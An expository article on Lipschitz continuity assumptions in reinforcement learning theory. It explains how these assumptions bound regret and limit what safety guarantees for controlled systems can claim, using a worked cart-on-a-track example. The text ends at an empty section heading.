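# Lipschitz assumptions in reinforcement learning theory and what they let safety guarantees claim

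## What a Lipschitz assumption says and why learning theory needs one

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial. It observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When situations and actions are continuous, as positions, speeds and motor forces are, the agent can never try them all. Any theorem about its performance then needs an assumption that links what the agent has tried to what it has not. The usual choice is Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz if the change in its output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, appears in bounds on the reward the agent loses while it learns. It also appears in guarantees that a robot or other controlled system will stay out of dangerous states. There, the constant determines how far beyond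 the tested states the guarantee holds.

### The learning problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action.

A cart moves along a track one metre long. The state s is its position, between 0 and 1. The action a is a move of up to half a metre in either direction. The next position is s + a, unless a buffer at either end of the track stops the cart. The reward is 1 − |s − 0.8|, which is highest when the cart is at the 0.8 metre mark. The agent starts without the reward formula or the rule that determines the cart's next position.

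In many theorems, learning consists of K episodes of H steps each. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. V* and Q* are these functions for the best policy. If an episode has 20 steps and the cart starts at 0.3, the best policy moves the cart to 0.8 at once and collects a total reward of 0.5 + 19 = 19.5. A policy that leaves the cart at 0.3 collects 10.

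Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all episodes, where each shortfall is V* at the starting state minus the value of the policy the agent used. An agent that never moves the cart has a regret of 9.5K after K episodes, so its regret grows linearly. Theorists look for sublinear regret, where the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. In *Local Linearity*, Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024) call an algorithm with this property "no-regret" and count achieving it in continuous spaces among the field's major open problems.

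### Lipschitz functions and Lipschitz MDPs

For a function f between two spaces that each have a notion of distance, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the Lipschitz constant as a supremum of ratios:

L = sup over x ≠ x′ of (distance between f(x) and f(x′)) / (distance between x and x′)

For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope between any two points on its graph. The function can have kinks, as the cart's reward does at 0.8, but a jump makes L infinite because the output changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

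The constant is meaningful only with a stated metric. If the engineer measures the track in centimetres instead of metres, the same cart's reward constant drops from 1 to 0.01. A poorly chosen metric can also place states with very different values close together. In *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a maze, where two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in Euclidean distance, but the agent may need many steps to get from one to the other, so their values can differ widely. They argue that assuming Q* is smooth amounts to assuming that the metric reflects how quickly the agent can travel between points.

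A Lipschitz MDP applies the idea to both parts of the model. Write x = (s, a) for a state-action pair and D for the distance between pairs, which for the cart is the difference in position plus the difference in move. Sinclair, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Discretization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the two conditions, here with L_P for the constant of the dynamics:

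|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L_r · D(x, x′)

W(P(· | x), P(· | x′)) ≤ L_P · D(x, x′)

W is the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions. For the cart, both constants equal 1, and that limits which theorems apply. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) requires a dynamics constant strictly below 1, meaning the dynamics must bring neighbouring states closer together. The cart narrowly fails this condition because the same move applied from two positions leaves them as far apart as before.

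Sinclair and colleagues separately assume that V* and Q* are also Lipschitz, with a constant L_V. Smooth rewards and dynamics do not always guarantee this over an infinite horizon. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives a counterexample in which every step doubles the state until it reaches 1. For the value of a particular policy, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds a smoothness condition on the policy, since a policy that abruptly reverses its move at some position can make its value function discontinuous.

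### Why the distance between distributions matters

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Older regret theory often used total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The two measures behave very differently for deterministic systems.

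If the cart makes the same move from two positions 0.01 apart and lands at 0.60 in one case and 0.61 in the other, the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is 0.01. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the event "the cart stands at exactly 0.60" has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. It stays at 1 however close the starting positions are, as long as the landing positions differ. A Lipschitz condition in total variation therefore needs a constant of at least 100 at a separation of 0.01 and at least 10,000 at 0.0001, and no finite constant works for all pairs. Yang, Ni and Wang (2019), in *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret*, conclude that the condition "almost never holds for deterministic systems", and such systems are common in robotics.

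The total variation condition can hold when movement is noisy, but its constant grows as the noise shrinks. If the wheels slip by a random, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, the next-position distributions overlap and the total variation constant is about 0.4/σ. That is 40 per metre for a slip of one centimetre and 400 for one millimetre. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, assume a condition of this type, measured in the L1 norm (twice the total variation distance), and their regret bound is proportional to the constant. A more precise motor therefore weakens the guarantee, which is odd for a theory of control. The Wasserstein constant stays at 1 for any σ, because matching each slip from the first position with the same slip from the second keeps the two positions the same distance apart.

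Asadi and colleagues also prefer the Wasserstein distance, in their case for measuring the error of a learned model. In their example, the true environment adds or subtracts a number c₁ at random, and the model adds or subtracts c₂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite unless the two numbers are equal. Total variation is 1 whenever the possible outcomes do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, so it is small when the model is nearly correct.

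By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, if V is Lipschitz with constant L_V, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most L_V times the Wasserstein distance between them. In the cart example, V* changes by at most 2 per metre because starting farther from the mark lowers the reward on two steps. Next positions 0.01 metres apart therefore differ in value by at most 0.02. A total variation distance of 1 only bounds the difference by the full range of V*.

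Wasserstein distance bounds only how much two distributions can differ in their averages of functions that vary gradually, while total variation bounds how much they can differ in the probability of any event. Two next states can be a millimetre apart with one on the track and the other past its edge. A safety argument in Wasserstein distance therefore needs a measure of danger that changes gradually, such as the distance to the edge, and cannot work directly with whether a fall has occurred.

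### The hidden ball

With finitely many states and actions, a Lipschitz assumption is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues show that in a deterministic MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, a simple algorithm has regret of at most S·A·H, however long it runs. The agent loses at most one episode's worth of reward the first time it tries each state-action pair, and after that it knows the pair's reward and next state. Rounding the cart's positions and moves to 100 values each gives a bound of 200,000 for 20-step episodes. Halving both spacings raises the bound to 800,000, and with continuous positions and moves it is infinite.

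The problem itself causes this failure, so no algorithm can avoid it. The cart's state-action pairs fill a square of side 1. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere and the agent tries N pairs. In the metric D, a ball of radius r is a diamond of area 2r², so N such balls cover an area of at most 2Nr². If that is less than 1, some pair lies farther than r from every pair the agent tried. After 10,000 tries, for example, some pair is still more than 0.007 from all of them. Now consider a second MDP that is identical except that it gives a reward of 1 at that pair and in a small ball around it that contains none of the pairs the agent tried. The agent sees the same data in both MDPs, so it behaves the same way in both and misses the only reward in the second.

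Random exploration does not solve this problem. If the square is divided into M cells, N tries can visit at most N of them, so at least one cell has a probability of at most N/M of being visited. The reward could be in that cell, and M can be as large as we like. The same argument applies to a hazard. If one particular move from one particular position tips the cart over and every other position-move pair is harmless, no number of safe trials elsewhere can distinguish a dangerous cart from a safe one. Unlike finding a hidden reward, finding the hazard requires the agent to tip the cart over.

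Some restriction on the possible MDPs is therefore unavoidable, as Gottesman and colleagues and *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* agree. One alternative to a Lipschitz condition is to assume that rewards and dynamics are linear in a list of known features. This gives much better regret, but Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2021), in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, object that such guarantees depend on choosing the features perfectly and degrade badly when the choice is wrong. The Lipschitz condition requires far less knowledge. Maran and colleagues describe Lipschitz MDPs as a much wider family than the classical linear-quadratic models of control theory, with correspondingly weak regret guarantees.

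A Lipschitz constant removes the hidden ball by limiting how tall a spike can be for its width. If f has constant L and the agent has measured f(x), then f(x′) lies within L · D(x, x′) of that measurement. With several measurements the agent can take the tightest combination:

upper bound at x′ = smallest value of f(x) + L · D(x, x′) over all visited x

lower bound at x′ = largest value of f(x) − L · D(x, x′) over all visited x

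Suppose the agent has measured the cart's reward as 0.7 at position 0.5 and 0.9 at position 0.9. With L = 1, the reward at position 0.6 must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The true value is 0.8, so any lower upper bound would have excluded it.

Yang and colleagues build their algorithm on the upper bound. They prove that this bound agrees with the data at visited state-action pairs, never falls below the true function, and is Lipschitz with the same constant. Since the agent cannot measure Q* in a single visit, the algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it adds the observed reward to the upper bound for the next state, then uses the distance rule to extend the sum to unvisited pairs. The agent takes the action with the highest upper bound. This leads it to try pairs far from its experience, where the bound is loose, until measurements there lower the bound.

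### An existing constant and a known one

"Assume that the MDP is Lipschitz" can mean that a theorem needs only some finite L to exist, or that the algorithm may need to know the value of L. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues uses the value to compute its bounds. Sinclair and colleagues also give their algorithm the constants, and Ortner and Ryabko use L to set the error margin for states that their method groups together.

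Assuming only that a finite Lipschitz constant exists guarantees little at any fixed amount of data. A reward that peaks at 1 and falls linearly to zero over a distance of 1/L is Lipschitz with constant L. For L = 150, this spike has a radius of less than 0.007 and fits into the gap that 10,000 tries must leave in the cart's square. If we know only that L is finite, we cannot rule out such spikes, however narrow, so we can expect the agent's average loss to vanish eventually but cannot say when.

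Not knowing the Lipschitz constant may be tolerable when the goal is low regret. Ortner and Ryabko describe running the algorithm with several guesses, using the one that yields the most reward, and retrying the others from time to time because no guess can be ruled out permanently. Regret remains sublinear, but in one dimension it grows as T^(4/5) over T steps, compared with T^(3/4) when the constant is known. Ignoring other factors, that about doubles the regret at a million steps, though they suspect that a better method would narrow the difference.

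Gottesman and colleagues tested a Lipschitz-based algorithm, published by Ni and colleagues in 2019, on a simulated swimming task whose value function has jumps, so no finite value of L is correct. They ran it for 50 episodes with values of L spanning several orders of magnitude. Total reward was highest at about L = 1. Much larger values made the agent explore too much. Much smaller values made it explore poorly, and its average returns were low and varied widely between runs. If only reward matters, then, one can tune L like any other setting.

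To certify safety, an agent needs a value of L at least as large as the true constant before it makes its first move. In the track example, the two measurements were 0.7 at position 0.5 and 0.9 at position 0.9. With a guess of L = 10, the bounds at position 0.6 are true but useless, because they exclude no reward between 0 and 1. With a guess of L = 0.5, the upper and lower bounds meet at exactly 0.75. That answer is wrong, but the data don't reveal the error because both measurements are consistent with the guess. If the measured quantity were a safety margin, this kind of error could certify an unsafe state. The agent also can't rank its guesses by trying them out, because the trial that exposes a bad guess may itself be an accident.

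## How the constants for rewards and dynamics combine over time

L_r and L_P each describe a single step, while Q* sums the rewards of a whole episode. An algorithm that extends estimates of Q* to unvisited state-action pairs needs a Lipschitz constant for Q*. L_r and L_P together give an upper bound on that constant. The bound can be very large, because a small difference between two starting states may grow at every step.

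### From one step to an episode

The derivation runs backwards from the end of the episode. With one step left, Q* is just the reward, so its slope is at most L_r. With more steps left,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected value of V*(s′)

where s′ is the next state and V* has one step fewer to go. Moving the pair (s, a) by a distance D changes the reward by at most L_r · D. It also shifts the next-state distribution by at most L_P · D in Wasserstein distance. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the expected value of V* then changes by at most L_P · D times the slope of V*. V* is no steeper than Q*, because it is the highest value of Q* over the actions: if no action's value changes by more than some amount, neither does the highest one. Writing Λ_h for the bound with h steps left,

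Λ_1 = L_r

Λ_h = L_r + L_P · Λ_(h−1)

and over a full episode

Λ_H = L_r · (1 + L_P + L_P² + … + L_P^(H−1))

L_P^i is the largest factor by which the starting difference can have been multiplied when the agent collects its reward i steps later. The table gives the bound for L_r = 1 and H = 100. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, V* lies between 0 and 100, so the bound rules nothing out for states farther apart than 100 divided by the slope. The last column shows this distance in metres, as for the cart.

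| L_P | Bound on the slope of V* | Distance beyond which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 20 | 5 m |
| 1 | 100 | 1 m |
| 1.05 | about 2,600 | 4 cm |
| 1.2 | about 4 × 10^8 | a quarter of a micrometre |

These are upper bounds, and the true slope may be far smaller. For the cart, with L_r = L_P = 1 and 20 steps, the bound is 20 per metre, while V* changes by at most 2 per metre. The derivation allows for a starting difference that lasts the whole episode, but the cart's best policy removes it within two moves. A theorem about all Lipschitz MDPs cannot assume that such a policy exists. *Local Linearity*, by Maran and colleagues, cites a lower bound on regret that grows as 2^H, so a better proof cannot remove the exponential growth for the class as a whole.

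### Discounting and the sampling rate

Many theorems have no fixed episode length. They weight the reward i steps ahead by γ^i instead, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, often 0.99. Each L_P in the recursion then comes with a factor γ. Asadi and colleagues derive the resulting bound by following value iteration, a method that starts from any guess at Q* and applies the recursion repeatedly. After n rounds the slope is at most L_r times the sum of the powers of γL_P so far, plus (γL_P)^n times the slope of the initial guess. If γL_P is below 1, the contribution of the guess vanishes and the bound settles at

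L_r / (1 − γL_P)

If γL_P is 1 or more, the sum diverges and the argument gives no bound. The bound grows sharply as γL_P approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_r = 1, it is 100 for L_P = 1, about 200 for L_P = 1.005 and 10,000 for L_P = 1.01, and there is no bound just above L_P = 1.0101.

*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) shows that this bound can be exact. In its example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward equals the state. The only action multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches either end. With γ = 0.75, the bound is about 7.27, and the value function has exactly this slope at zero. With γ = 0.9, γL_P is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite.

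A controller that acts more often has an L_P closer to 1, but it takes proportionally more steps, so faster sampling does not reduce how far nearby states move apart over a task. Suppose they move apart at a rate of λ per second. With a step every Δt seconds, L_P is e^(λΔt), and a task of T seconds has T/Δt steps. By the end, the starting difference has grown by a factor of e^(λT), whatever the value of Δt.

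For instance, at ten steps a second, L_P = 1.2 corresponds to a λ of about 1.8. At a hundred steps a second, the same λ gives an L_P of about 1.018, but a ten-second task has 1,000 steps instead of 100. If each reward is a tenth as large, so that the totals stay comparable, the bound on the slope of V* is about 4.5 × 10^8, slightly worse than before. An L_P of 1.018 is severe here, but it would be mild at one step a second, when the task would have only ten steps.

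The same holds with discounting. If the agent discounts at a rate of ρ per second, then γL_P = e^((λ−ρ)Δt). At any sampling rate, this is below 1 only if λ, the rate at which states separate, is below ρ.

### Fixed policies and feedback

The bound on V* contains no constant for the policy. From two nearby states the agent could always take the same action, so the comparison never involves a difference in actions. A fixed policy may prescribe different actions in the two states. If it is Lipschitz with constant L_π, two states a distance D apart lead to state-action pairs up to (1 + L_π) · D apart. The bound on the slope of Q for that policy becomes

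L_r / (1 − γL_P(1 + L_π))

and it holds only if γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1. Maran and colleagues, who credit the formula to Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), call this condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 1, L_π must be below about 0.01, so the cart's policy could vary its move by only a centimetre per metre of position. A policy that depends so little on the state can hardly control anything.

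In the formula, a larger L_π raises the bound even when the policy uses the state to correct deviations. If the cart always moves half the remaining distance to the 0.8 mark, L_π is 0.5, the factor per step is 1.5, and the bound over 20 undiscounted steps is about 6,650 per metre. The distance between two carts under this policy actually halves at every step, so the slope of the value function is just under 2. The relevant constant is that of the closed loop, the map from one state to the next with the policy in place. It is 0.5 here, and it cannot be found by multiplying separate constants for the policy and the dynamics.

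Stabilizing feedback can make the closed loop contract even where L_P is above 1. A balanced pole falls faster the more it leans, but a good controller brings it back to vertical. Because contraction depends on both the policy and the system, and a learning agent tries many policies, a safety certificate that relies on contraction requires establishing it for each policy before the agent uses that policy.

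### Errors in a learned model

Many agents learn a model of the dynamics and plan with it, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next. Small errors then accumulate by the same recursion. Asadi and colleagues assume that the model's next-state distribution lies within ε of the true one in Wasserstein distance, for every state and action. They then compare the model with the environment over a fixed sequence of actions. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L_M and adds a fresh error of at most ε, so after n steps the total is at most

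ε · (1 + L_M + L_M² + … + L_M^(n−1))

where L_M is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the environment. With an error of 1 mm per step and 100 steps, the bound is 10 cm for L_M = 1, 2.6 metres for 1.05 and 414 kilometres for 1.2. On a one-metre track, the last two figures exclude nothing.

Asadi and colleagues also bound the resulting error in the value function, for a process with a single action:

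γL_r ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_M))

This again requires γL_M below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_r = L_M = 1, a model error of 1 mm per step can shift the value by up to 9.9, when the highest possible value is 100. Both bounds are exact for linear dynamics and rewards if the model's error has the same size and direction at every step.

L_M is the smaller of the two constants, so fitting a smoother model lowers it. But a model that is too smooth must make larger errors. If the environment stretches the distance between two states from 50 to 60 cm and the model leaves it at 50, at least one of the two predictions is off by 5 cm or more. Asadi and colleagues varied the smoothness of a neural-network model by limiting the size of its weights, trained a policy inside the model, and then ran that policy in the task itself. They did this for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum.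 An intermediate Lipschitz constant gave the best results in both.

A fixed action sequence cannot correct errors as they arise. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound of the same form, but replaces L_M with a constant η that depends on both the policy and the model, and adds a factor for the steepness of the policy. Feedback that makes η small keeps the errors from compounding. Under the policy that halves the cart's distance to the mark at each step, errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 2 mm. Over 100 moves chosen in advance, they can add up to 10 cm.

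### When states separate faster than rewards fade

If γL_P exceeds 1, the value function may still be Lipschitz, because L_P reflects the worst single step anywhere in the state space. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) uses a more specific measure from chaos theory, the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. This is the long-run rate per step at which trajectories from nearby starting states separate under a given policy, so an initial distance δ grows to about δ · e^(λt) after t steps. For a deterministic Lipschitz policy with Lipschitz costs and dynamics, the paper shows that the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state if λ is below −log γ. This condition again compares separation with discounting, but along one trajectory.

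If λ is above −log γ, they prove a weaker property called Hölder continuity: moving the starting state by δ changes the value by at most a constant times δ^α. The exponent is

α = −log γ / λ

An exponent of 1 would make the function Lipschitz, and a smaller one permits infinite slopes. A rough calculation explains the formula. In a state space of size 1, the two trajectories are as far apart as the space allows after about log(1/δ)/λ steps. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of a reward to γ^(log(1/δ)/λ), which equals δ^α, and the possible difference in value is of this order. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, so halving the bound on the difference requires starting states about a thousand times closer together, compared with twice as close for a Lipschitz function.

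Wang and colleagues prove that the same exponent applies to the objective as a function of the policy's parameters. Policy gradient methods estimate the objective's slope and adjust the parameters in small steps along it, but with this exponent the slope may not exist.

The theorem guarantees a minimum level of smoothness but does not show that any particular function is rough. For example, if the cost is constant, the value function is flat however chaotic the dynamics are. Wang and colleagues show that no larger exponent holds in general, using a system much like the one that multiplies the state by 1.15. In that system, the value function's slope is infinite only at zero, an unstable equilibrium. The evidence for landscapes that are jagged throughout therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

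They gave a small neural-network policy random weights, estimated the policy gradient, and computed the objective at closely spaced points in that direction. To measure roughness, they perturbed the weights by random amounts with standard deviation σ. If the objective is Lipschitz, its variance under these perturbations shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a log-log plot of variance against σ has a slope of about 2 or more. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the slope was 1.980 at γ = 0.9.

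For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated Hölder exponent at the same γ was only 0.43. If this estimate is accurate, the paper's theorem implies that nearby trajectories separate by at least 28% per step. At γ = 0.99 and the same rate of separation, the guaranteed exponent would be no more than 0.04. The curves for the acrobot and the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both became more jagged as γ rose. The hopper's curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 and looked non-differentiable at 0.99, though stiff contact with the ground may have contributed to this.

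Because the weights were random, these results describe the landscape at the start of training, not near a policy that stabilizes the robot. The calculations also stopped after 1,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues point out that the objective is smooth over any finite horizon when the dynamics are differentiable. A fine enough plot of the acrobot's curve would therefore look smooth, but this is little help in practice because the curve was still jagged at a spacing of 10⁻⁷.

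### What noise smooths

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) places a Lipschitz condition on the expected value of V* over the next state, rather than on V* itself. For any two next-state distributions that can occur in the MDP, these expected values must differ by at most a constant L_U times the distance between the distributions' means. Noise in the dynamics averages V* over neighbouring states, so L_U can be finite even where V* jumps.

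For the cart with slipping wheels, L_U is at most the total variation constant, about 0.4/σ, times the range of V*. If the range is 100 and σ is 1 cm, L_U is at most 4,000 per metre, however steep V* is. With L_P = 1.2 and L_r = 1, the slope of Q* is then at most 1 + 1.2 × 4,000, or about 4,800, compared with the bound of 4 × 10^8 from the recursion without noise.

In the regret bound of Osband and Van Roy, L_U multiplies the regret from learning the dynamics. The part of that regret that grows with time is also proportional to the noise level, which offsets the rise in L_U as the noise shrinks. The other parts are not proportional to the noise level. A slip of 1 mm raises the bound on L_U to 40,000, and this argument gives no bound for a deterministic system. When Gottesman and colleagues added noise equal to 3% of the maximum move in their swimming task, the jumps in the value function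 disappeared but very steep slopes remained.

An agent can supply noise itself by randomizing its actions. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that Gaussian action noise smooths Q the way diffusion smooths a temperature profile. The variance of the noise corresponds to time, and the finest irregularities fade first as it increases. This helps explain why policy gradient methods often succeed on tasks with jagged landscapes.

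Randomizing the actions also changes the problem the agent solves. When researchers trained the hopper to stand, training failed both with too little noise, which left the landscape jagged, and with too much, which averaged away the best policy. They similarly explain the difficulty of controlling quadrotor drones, where the best policy sits on a narrow spike that noise flattens. Maran and colleagues find the same trade-off when a learner imitates an expert. Adding noise to the expert's actions gives a stronger guarantee, but only relative to the noisy expert, who may perform worse than the original.

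All these results concern averages over the noise. In the 2023 pendulum experiment by Wang and colleagues, the cost of a single noisy run varied erratically with the policy's weights, although the cost without noise changed almost linearly. A smooth average is enough for regret, which compares expected rewards. But a safety certificate has to cover nearly every run, and a smooth expected value does not limit how close one run comes to an unsafe state.

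## Regret bounds and the price of dimension and horizon

Regret bounds convert a Lipschitz constant into a number of trials, which is often very large. This number grows exponentially with the dimension d of the state-action space, and over long episodes it can also grow exponentially with the horizon H. The exponential growth with d occurs even when an episode has a single step.

### The rate for a one-step problem

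In a Lipschitz bandit, an agent repeatedly picks a point x in a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and receives a reward f(x) plus random noise. The function f lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.

A simple algorithm divides the cube into cells of width ε and tries only the centre of each cell. This gives it N = ε^(−d) options, and it loses reward in two ways.

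The best point in the cube may not be at the centre of its cell. The centre's reward is lower by at most Lε, so even an agent that knew the best cell from the start could lose up to TLε over T trials, which is called the discretization loss.

The agent also has to find the best cell. An average over n noisy rewards has an error of about 1/√n, so it takes about 1/Δ² trials to recognise an option that is worse than the best by Δ. Each of these trials costs Δ, so ruling out one such option costs about 1/Δ, and ruling out N of them costs N/Δ. Options closer than Δ to the best cost at most TΔ in total, even if the agent never rules them out. The sum N/Δ + TΔ is smallest at Δ = √(N/T), where it is about √(NT). Adding the two losses gives

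regret ≈ TLε + √(T · ε^(−d))

Narrower cells reduce the first term and raise the second. The terms are equal at ε = (L²T)^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is then, up to constants and logarithms,

L^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2))

The exponent of T is 2/3 for d = 1 and 9/10 for d = 8.

No algorithm can improve on this rate for all Lipschitz functions. Suppose f is flat except for a bump in one unknown cell, like the hidden ball earlier but with its height limited by L to about Lε. Detecting the bump takes about 1/(Lε)² trials in a cell, so searching all the cells takes about ε^(−d)/(Lε)² trials, which equals T at the value of ε above. An agent with T trials can therefore easily miss the bump, and it then loses about Lε on every trial.

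### The rate in trials

For the average loss per trial to fall to η, the agent needs about

T ≈ L^d · η^(−(d+2))

trials. The formula has a simple reading: cells of width η/L keep the discretization loss below η, there are (L/η)^d of them, and each needs about 1/η² trials to average out the noise. The table shows the result for η = 0.1.

| d | L | Trials | Time at ten trials a second |
|---|---|---|---|
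| 1 | 1 | 10^3 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 10^4 | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 1 | 10^10 | 32 years |
| 8 | 10 | 10^18 | 3 billion years |

In eight dimensions, halving the target loss multiplies the number of trials needed by 1,024, and doubling the data reduces the average loss by only 7%. Without noise, each cell needs one trial instead of a hundred, but the case in the third row still takes 10^8 trials.

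The same conversion works for MDPs. Maran, Metelli and colleagues note in *Projection by Convolution* (2024) that an algorithm with regret C · T^β yields a single policy within η of the best after about (C/η)^(1/(1−β)) samples. Running the algorithm and randomly picking one of the policies it used is enough. For the rate above, the exponent 1/(1−β) is d + 2.

Even when an agent has a generative model, a simulator that it can query at any state and action, the best possible sample count for Lipschitz problems grows as η^(−(d+2)). High dimensions therefore require many samples because the agent must cover the space, not because the right states are hard to reach.

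In an appendix to *Local Linearity*, Maran and colleagues show that learning fails if the dimension d grows in proportion to log K, because the average loss after K one-step episodes, about K^(−1/(d+2)), then stops shrinking. The standard simulated hopper has 11 state variables and 3 motor commands, so d = 14. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the average loss after a million such episodes is about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

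### From one step to whole episodes

In an MDP, the cells contain state-action pairs, and the agent compares values of Q* instead of single rewards, so the discretization loss depends on L_V, the slope of Q*. The agent also has to use what it learns about next states, and how it does so affects the regret rate.

Ortner and Ryabko consider finitely many actions and a single run without resets. For each cell and action, their algorithm estimates the probability of landing in every other cell. It then follows the best policy of the most favourable MDP consistent with these estimates. Estimating a distribution over N cells from m visits leaves an error of about √(N/m), compared with √(1/m) for a single average. This raises the regret due to estimation error from √(NT) to N√T. With n cells along each of d state dimensions, N is n^d, and balancing n^d · √T against the discretization regret T/n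 gives a regret of T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). They also prove a lower bound, but it grows only as √T, leaving a wide gap to the upper bound.

Q-learning keeps one value for each cell at each step of the episode, instead of estimating the whole transition distribution. After each visit, it moves that value towards the observed reward plus the highest value available at the next state. Net-Q-learning, which Song and Sun published in 2019, does this on a fixed grid. It achieves regret of order K^((d+1)/(d+2)), which has the same exponent as the one-step problem and is the best possible for Lipschitz MDPs.

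Kernel-based methods replace the grid with regression. The KOVI algorithm assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities belong to a family of functions defined by a known kernel, usually a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν. It also needs an upper bound on their RKHS norm, which measures how irregular they are relative to the kernel. Maran and colleagues point out that its regret bound is sublinear only if d is below 2ν. In eight dimensions, that requires ν above 4.

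| Method | Main assumption | Regret | Where the constants enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortner and Ryabko | Rewards and transitions Lipschitz in the state, transitions in the L1 norm | T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), where d counts only the state | Proportional to L, √A and the largest long-run advantage of one starting state over another |
| Q-learning on a fixed grid | Q* Lipschitz | K^((d+1)/(d+2)) | L_V^(d/(d+2)) with the best cell width, times a power of H |
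| KOVI | Rewards and transitions in the space of a known Matérn kernel | K^((ν+3d/2)/(2ν+d)) | H² and the bound on the RKHS norm |
| Adaptive Q-learning | Q* Lipschitz | K^((z+1)/(z+2)), where z is the zooming dimension | As on a fixed grid |

### Zooming in on good regions

A fixed grid has the same resolution everywhere, even where earlier samples have shown that the reward is poor. The zooming algorithm, which Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal introduced for one-step problems in 2008, refines only the promising regions.

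The agent keeps a list of points to try. For each point it records the average reward so far and a margin c for the error of that average, which is about 1/√n after n tries. Each point also represents a ball of radius c/L around it, because rewards inside that ball differ from its own by at most c. Every trial then has three steps:

1. If some part of the space lies outside all the balls, the agent adds an uncovered point to the list.
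2. It tries the point with the highest score, where the score is the average reward plus 2c. One c allows for noise, and the other for better points elsewhere in the ball.
3. It updates the point's average and margin. The ball shrinks, which may uncover space for new points.

Promising points attract more trials, so their balls shrink and new points fill the gaps around them. Poor regions keep a few wide balls.

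The ball that contains the best point always has a score at least as high as the best reward. The agent therefore tries a point with loss Δ only while its margin c is at least Δ/3, so it tries that point at most about 9/Δ² times, up to logarithmic factors. For the same reason, the balls around points with a loss of about Δ never shrink below a radius of about Δ/(3L). New points must lie outside existing balls, so these points are at least that far apart.

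The regret thus depends on how many points with a loss of about Δ fit into the space at this spacing. If that number grows as Δ^(−z), z is the zooming dimension. Each such point adds about 1/Δ to the regret, so together they add Δ^(−(z+1)), while points with smaller losses add at most TΔ. These two amounts are equal at Δ = T^(−1/(z+2)), which gives a regret of T^((z+1)/(z+2)).

The value of z depends on the shape of the peak:

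- If the reward falls linearly in every direction from a single peak, the points with loss Δ lie within a distance proportional to Δ. A fixed number of them fits at the required spacing, so z = 0 and regret grows as √T in any dimension. That fixed number still grows exponentially with d.
- If the peak is rounded, so that the loss grows with the square of the distance, the near-optimal region has a width of √Δ and z = d/2. For d = 8 and η = 0.1, this means about 10^6 trials instead of 10^10, up to constants.
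- If the reward depends on only one coordinate, the near-optimal region is a slab across the whole cube and z = d − 1. The agent keeps refining a region where the other coordinates make no difference.

Sinclair and colleagues extended this approach to MDPs in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithms split a cell once the agent has visited it often enough for the statistical error to fall to the cell's width. Here z is defined using Q*, by how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state.

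For the cart, d is 2. The near-optimal pairs form a narrow strip across the square of positions and moves, because every position has one best move and nearby moves are slightly worse. This gives z = 1 and reduces the exponent from 3/4 to 2/3. The exponent cannot fall further because every state has a best action, so the near-optimal pairs extend over the whole state space and z is at least the dimension of the state. Zooming can reduce how often the agent tries poor actions, but the exponent still grows with the dimension of the state.

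### The lower bound that grows with the horizon

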